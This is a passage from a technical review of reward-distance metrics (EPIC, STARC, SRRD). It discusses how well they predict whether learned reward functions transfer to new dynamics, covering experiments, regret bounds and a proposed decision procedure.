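| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the regression and preference models had by far the smallest EPIC distances, and only those two trained good policies after the wall moved.

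The two adversarial IRL rewards failed even in the original maze, before the wall was moved. Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a reward together, and those policies did about as well there as one trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did terribly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the accompanying policy makes, but poor on the different ones a new policy makes. Anyone who judged the rewards by the accompanying policies would have been badly misled, but could have detected the problem from the EPIC distances.

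Training a new policy in the original maze exposes this failure just as well, though, so it isn't a failure of transfer. The returns of these new policies divide the rewards in the table into good and bad exactly as the returns after the move do. The experiment therefore includes no reward that works in one maze and fails in the other, which is what a transfer test is meant to detect.

The comparison also includes very few rewards. Among the four learned ones, the rank correlation between a small distance and a high return under the new dynamics is 0.8, but a random ordering of four rewards would score at least this high one time in six. If we add Mirage, the reward built to mislead these distances, the correlation drops to 0.6 with mixture coverage and −0.1 with random coverage. The returns also fall into two groups, one above −7 and one below −22. EPIC evidently separates good rewards from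 very bad ones here, but the table doesn't support finer distinctions. The preference model produced a better policy than the regression model, even though its distance was about twice as large.

Gleave and colleagues fill part of the gap with snapshots of the reward models taken during training, which add rewards of middling quality. Distance and regret fell together as the models improved. However, the snapshots are successive versions of the same few models, so they don't count as independent cases.

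These returns are noisy, even for the true reward. After the move, policies trained on the true reward did worse than policies trained on the preference model, and the 95% intervals don't overlap (−7.14 to −5.82, against −5.22 to −4.88). If we take −5.04 as the best known return, the true reward has a "regret" of 1.55, which can only come from imperfect training. A difference of that size between two learned rewards would therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

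The difference between −22.7 and −29.0 doesn't show that state-only rewards transfer better, because both rewards had failed in the original maze and had nothing useful to transfer. Each row is also a single reward function, the best of five training runs. The confidence intervals cover repeated policy training on that one function, not the variation from rerunning adversarial IRL. Gleave and colleagues used five runs because the method's results vary so much.

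To compare domains, one would fit R(s), R(s,a) and R(s,a,s') to the same data by the same method many times, and look at the fits that work in the original maze. Point Maze would be a poor place to do this because its true reward doesn't depend on the next state. A regression model of the form R(s,a) therefore can't fail there as it does in the two-state example.

### Training a new policy in the old environment

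The collapse of the adversarial rewards suggests that a learned reward should at least be able to train a new policy in the environment it came from. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied how often rewards learned from preferences fail to do this. It calls the policy trained alongside the reward the *sampler*, and a policy later trained from scratch on the frozen reward a *relearner*.

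The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Over 50 rounds, a synthetic labeller made 2,000 comparisons between 50-step fragments of the sampler's behaviour. The number of comparisons stayed the same while the sampler's total training varied, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, there were ten learned rewards and five relearners trained on each reward.

More training made the samplers better and the relearners worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons contain few examples of how to get from bad behaviour to good. A relearner starts with bad behaviour and needs those examples, while the sampler no longer does.

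They also built a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler rarely goes outside, so the reward network has little data there and sometimes gives very high values to outside squares. With one network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. If the networks' errors outside are independent, averaging five of them cuts the typical error by more than half (a factor of √5), so fewer outside squares have falsely high values that could attract an agent.

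McKinney and colleagues tested EPIC directly in one of their smaller experiments. On a 10 × 10 grid with a reward in one corner, they measured the distance between the learned and true rewards as they increased the sampler's training. Beyond 400,000 steps the distance went up, but the relearners didn't get noticeably worse. This is consistent with the regret bound, which doesn't imply that a large distance is harmful. In such a simple task, a reward can also be wrong about many squares and still lead the agent to the right corner.

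The dynamics stayed the same in all these experiments, but a reward that trains relearners well can still fail in another environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example. The researchers trained a model of the form R(s,s') by regression on an expert's transitions in a small grid called CoinFlipGoal. The model's output closely matched the true reward on those transitions, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, suggested that it had learned a different rule. In a modified grid with an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, giving a true return of 0.

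A distance computed only on CoinFlipGoal transitions would have missed this, because the two rewards agree there. Detecting it would have required transitions from the modified grid, or at least some where the model's rule and the true rule give different results.

### Choosing a trained skill by its EPIC distance

*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) puts EPIC to a practical use that also tests how well it ranks rewards. The agent first trains without a task and learns a family of *skills*. Each skill is a policy with a numerical code, and a network called the discriminator scores how well a transition fits a given code. That score can serve as the skill's reward function.

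For a new task, the method searches for the code whose reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward, and the agent starts with the corresponding skill. Both rewards have the form R(s,s'), with no action, so the canonicalization averages only over states. Adeniji and colleagues draw these states uniformly from the robot's workspace, so choosing a skill takes no steps in the environment.

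The table compares the chosen skill's return, before any training on the task, with the best result from methods that choose by trying skills out. The numbers are averages over three runs on robot-arm tasks and are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Smallest EPIC distance | Best method that tries skills out | Random skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 95.9 | 97.3 | 16.7 |
| Push a block | 80.2 | 75.4 | 51.5 |
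| Kettle | 105 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Slide cabinet | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Hinge cabinet | 175 | 175 | 7.0 |
| Light switch | 182 | 208 | 53.7 |

(The first column of results uses the cross-entropy method, which samples codes, keeps the best and samples again near them.)

EPIC clearly finds good skills here, but the results were less consistent on longer tasks that chain several skills. In one task, where the robot must push a block around a barrier, three ways of searching for the smallest distance gave returns of 43, 48 and 88, and trying skills out gave 65.

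This is encouraging evidence about ranking, since the search has to pick one good reward from a continuous range. But the setting is the reverse of the transfer problem, because the task changes while the dynamics stay the same, and the policies already exist. The method also needs the task's reward as a function it can evaluate anywhere in the workspace.

### When does a recovered reward work elsewhere?

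The theoretical requirement is stricter than these experiments suggest. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a reward learned from an expert can work in general under new dynamics and safety constraints only if it matches the expert's reward up to a constant.

The theorem is consistent with the fact that shaping is harmless under any dynamics, because it is about rewards of the form R(s,a), which can contain shaping only as an average over the training dynamics. Among rewards of this form, the only shaping that remains harmless under every change in dynamics is a constant.

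A finite set of demonstrations can't be expected to recover a reward exactly, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows some error. It calls a recovered reward *ε-transferable* to a set of dynamics if, under each of them, the best policy for the recovered reward is at most ε worse than the best policy for the true reward, as measured by the true reward.

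The paper then connects this loss to a reward distance. Take two rewards of the form R(s,a) and some dynamics P. Subtract one from the other, remove as much averaged shaping under P as possible, and let d be the length of what remains. For soft policies, the regret under P satisfies

a × d² ≤ regret ≤ b × d²,

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the environment and on how random the policies are. The distance d is close to STARC with the minimal canonicalization. It skips the normalization because the policies' known randomness fixes the scale.

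The right distance for predicting regret is the one under the *deployment* dynamics. Demonstrations make the distance small only under the dynamics in which the expert acted, and the paper gives an example where the result is as bad as possible.

There are two states, good and bad, and two actions, with γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the first expert's environment, every action leads to the bad state with probability 0.75. In the second expert's environment, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β. Suppose the learner recovers the exact negative of the true reward. The first expert is still optimal under this reward, because its actions don't affect which state comes next. The second expert is very nearly optimal, because its actions barely affect the next state.

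If β is 0.01, the second expert takes the better action with probability 0.502. Distinguishing this from a coin flip would take roughly 200,000 recorded decisions. If we knew both experts' policies exactly, the conditions in earlier work would guarantee recovery of the true reward for any β above zero.

Suppose the negated reward is deployed in an environment where the agent can stay in the good state or leave it, and always returns from the other state on the next step. Always staying gives an average return of 9.5 over the two possible starts. An agent that maximizes the negated reward leaves whenever it can, and gets 5.0. This failure could not be predicted from the experts' apparent optimality, but a direct comparison with the true reward would have revealed the problem, since the EPIC distance between a reward and its negative is always 1.

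### How different do the experts' environments have to be?

For given dynamics, the averaged shaping terms form a linear subspace of the space of rewards, and the orientation of this subspace depends on the dynamics. Demonstrations from one expert place the true reward near a shifted copy of the subspace for that expert's environment. Demonstrations from a second expert, under different dynamics, place it near a shifted copy of another subspace. The region near both copies is small if they cross at a wide angle, but long and thin if they are almost parallel. In the second case, the recovered reward can fit both experts and still be far from the true one.

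The relevant quantity is the *second principal angle* θ between the two subspaces. (The first is always zero, because constant rewards belong to both.) If each expert is within e of optimal by the recovered reward, then under any dynamics whatsoever the regret is at most

C × e / sin²(θ/2).

The angle matters enormously. At 60 degrees, dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies the error by 4, and at 2 degrees by about 3,300.

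With a single expert, the guarantee covers only dynamics close to the expert's own. The bound is the larger of two terms. The first is proportional to e, so it shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is proportional to D² sin²(θ_max), where D is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner considers and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the training and deployment dynamics. More data from the same environment doesn't reduce the second term, but limiting the size of the rewards or the change in dynamics does. The change must be smaller when the horizon is longer, because the bound on sin θ_max contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

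The constant C is too large for these guarantees to give useful numerical bounds. With two actions, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and the usual entropy-based soft policies at temperature 1, the product of just two of its factors is about two trillion. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the constants tend to be large and notes that they describe the worst case.

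Its experiment is more informative, and comes closer to the five-step test than one might expect from a theory paper. Two experts act in a windy grid, where with probability β the wind pushes one expert north and the other east. The learner gets between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each, and β ranges from 0.01 to 1. New policies are then trained on the recovered reward in two other grids. One has a south wind, and the other has no wind but every action moves the agent in a different direction from before.

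When stronger wind made the experts' environments more different, the recovered reward came closer to the true one and regret fell in both new grids. The distance here ignores only constants. For rewards of the form R(s,a), EPIC ignores only constants and scale, so the result supports measuring with EPIC when the new dynamics are unknown. But the paper plots distance and regret separately for each setting, so we can't see how well distance predicts regret for individual rewards.

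A reward can transfer to a particular environment without being fully recovered. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which any reward that fits two experts is guaranteed to produce an optimal policy in a third environment. It is enough, for instance, that everything the two experts leave undetermined is also averaged shaping in the third environment. The paper also proves that demonstrations leave part of the reward undetermined in environments with variables that no action influences, such as the weather.

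Everything above concerns rewards of the form R(s,a). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that if the learner allows R(s,a,s') and has only demonstrations, next-state redistribution can make the reward arbitrary wherever the dynamics change. It also shows that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity unless one already contains all the information in the other. According to the paper, most common sources are ambiguous in similar ways if they come from a single environment, so adding another environment will often help more than adding another kind of feedback.

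### Newer distances and language models

The tests of SRRD, the distance for sparse data, kept the dynamics fixed, so they don't involve transfer. But Nyanhongo and colleagues propose uses that would depend on how well SRRD predicts performance, such as screening candidate rewards before training, or checking, without training a policy in every round, whether inverse reinforcement learning has converged.

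For the reward models used to train language models, Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that future distances treat criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning separately. Transfer would mean something different for these models. When a language model writes a single answer, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the next state is the longer text. These dynamics are deterministic and don't change at deployment, so redistribution among possible next states can't occur. The prompts and the model's style of writing do change, which makes coverage the main problem. But in a conversation or a task with tools, the user's replies and the tools' outputs are part of the dynamics, and they can change.

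### A decision procedure

It makes sense to begin by training one new policy on the frozen reward in the training environment, whatever the deployment environment is. A reward that fails there isn't worth measuring further. After that, which distance to use depends on how much we know about the deployment dynamics.

| Deployment dynamics | Distance | Reward domain | Coverage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
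| Known, or available to sample | STARC, computed in the deployment environment | R(s,a,s'), or R(s,a) if the training data come from that environment | States that competent policies reach there, with every action | Errors in the value functions |
| Close to training | The largest STARC distance over several plausible versions of the dynamics | R(s,a,s') with limited values, learned from labels or comparisons | Training transitions, with extra samples of rare outcomes | Rare outcomes that become common |
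| Unknown | EPIC | R(s,a,s') for labels or comparisons; R(s) for demonstrations, if the task depends only on the state | Broad, including transitions that only become possible later | Mirages outside the coverage, and no useful limit on regret |

**Known dynamics.** If we can sample the deployment environment, we could train a policy there on every candidate reward, but the distance is worth using when there are many candidates. We can rank them by STARC, train policies on the closest few, and add those policies' transitions to the coverage in case one has found a mirage. Comparing a reward with its shaped copy is essential here, because errors in the value functions can make equivalent rewards look far apart. If they do, EPIC on deployment transitions is a reasonable second check.

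**Dynamics close to training.** Here we can work out how much a change could cost. Suppose the learned reward has a STARC distance of zero under the training dynamics. After suitable scaling and shaping, its error then averages to zero over the next states for every state and action. Let w be the largest gap between the errors for two next states of the same state and action, and suppose the change moves at most a probability of δ from some next states to others. The average error per step is then at most δw, so each policy's return is off by at most δw/(1 − γ). Choosing between two policies involves two such returns, and therefore

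regret ≤ 2δw/(1 − γ).

For the learned R(s,a) in the two-state example, the errors for x are 1 and −1, so w = 2 and the bound is 40δ. If the probability that x leads to state 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the regret is at most 0.4, and it stays at zero until the probability passes 0.75. The reward that gives −50 and 50 for x's two outcomes, in place of 1 and −1, also has a STARC distance of zero in training, but its w is 102, and the same change in probability gives a bound of about 20. w is therefore worth reporting next to the distance. We can only estimate w from outcomes that appear in the sample, so rare outcomes need extra coverage.

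Skalse and Abate's results on ambiguity rule out R(s,a,s') when the new dynamics are unknown and the only data are demonstrations from one environment. Labels and comparisons are better, but even unlimited comparisons of possible behaviour leave the reward of impossible transitions undetermined. If someone later removes a wall, the data will not have constrained the network's reward for walking through the gap. People should therefore label some of the transitions that a plausible change would make possible, and include them when they compute the EPIC distance.

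A small EPIC distance with broad coverage is a reason to stress-test the learned reward by training new policies on it in several simulated environments with different dynamics and inspecting what they do. If a policy seeks out transitions that the learned reward wrongly scores highly, those transitions belong in both the training data and the coverage distribution. A large distance is a reason to check which transitions cause it before rejecting the reward, because the two rewards may disagree about outcomes that are unlikely in every plausible environment.
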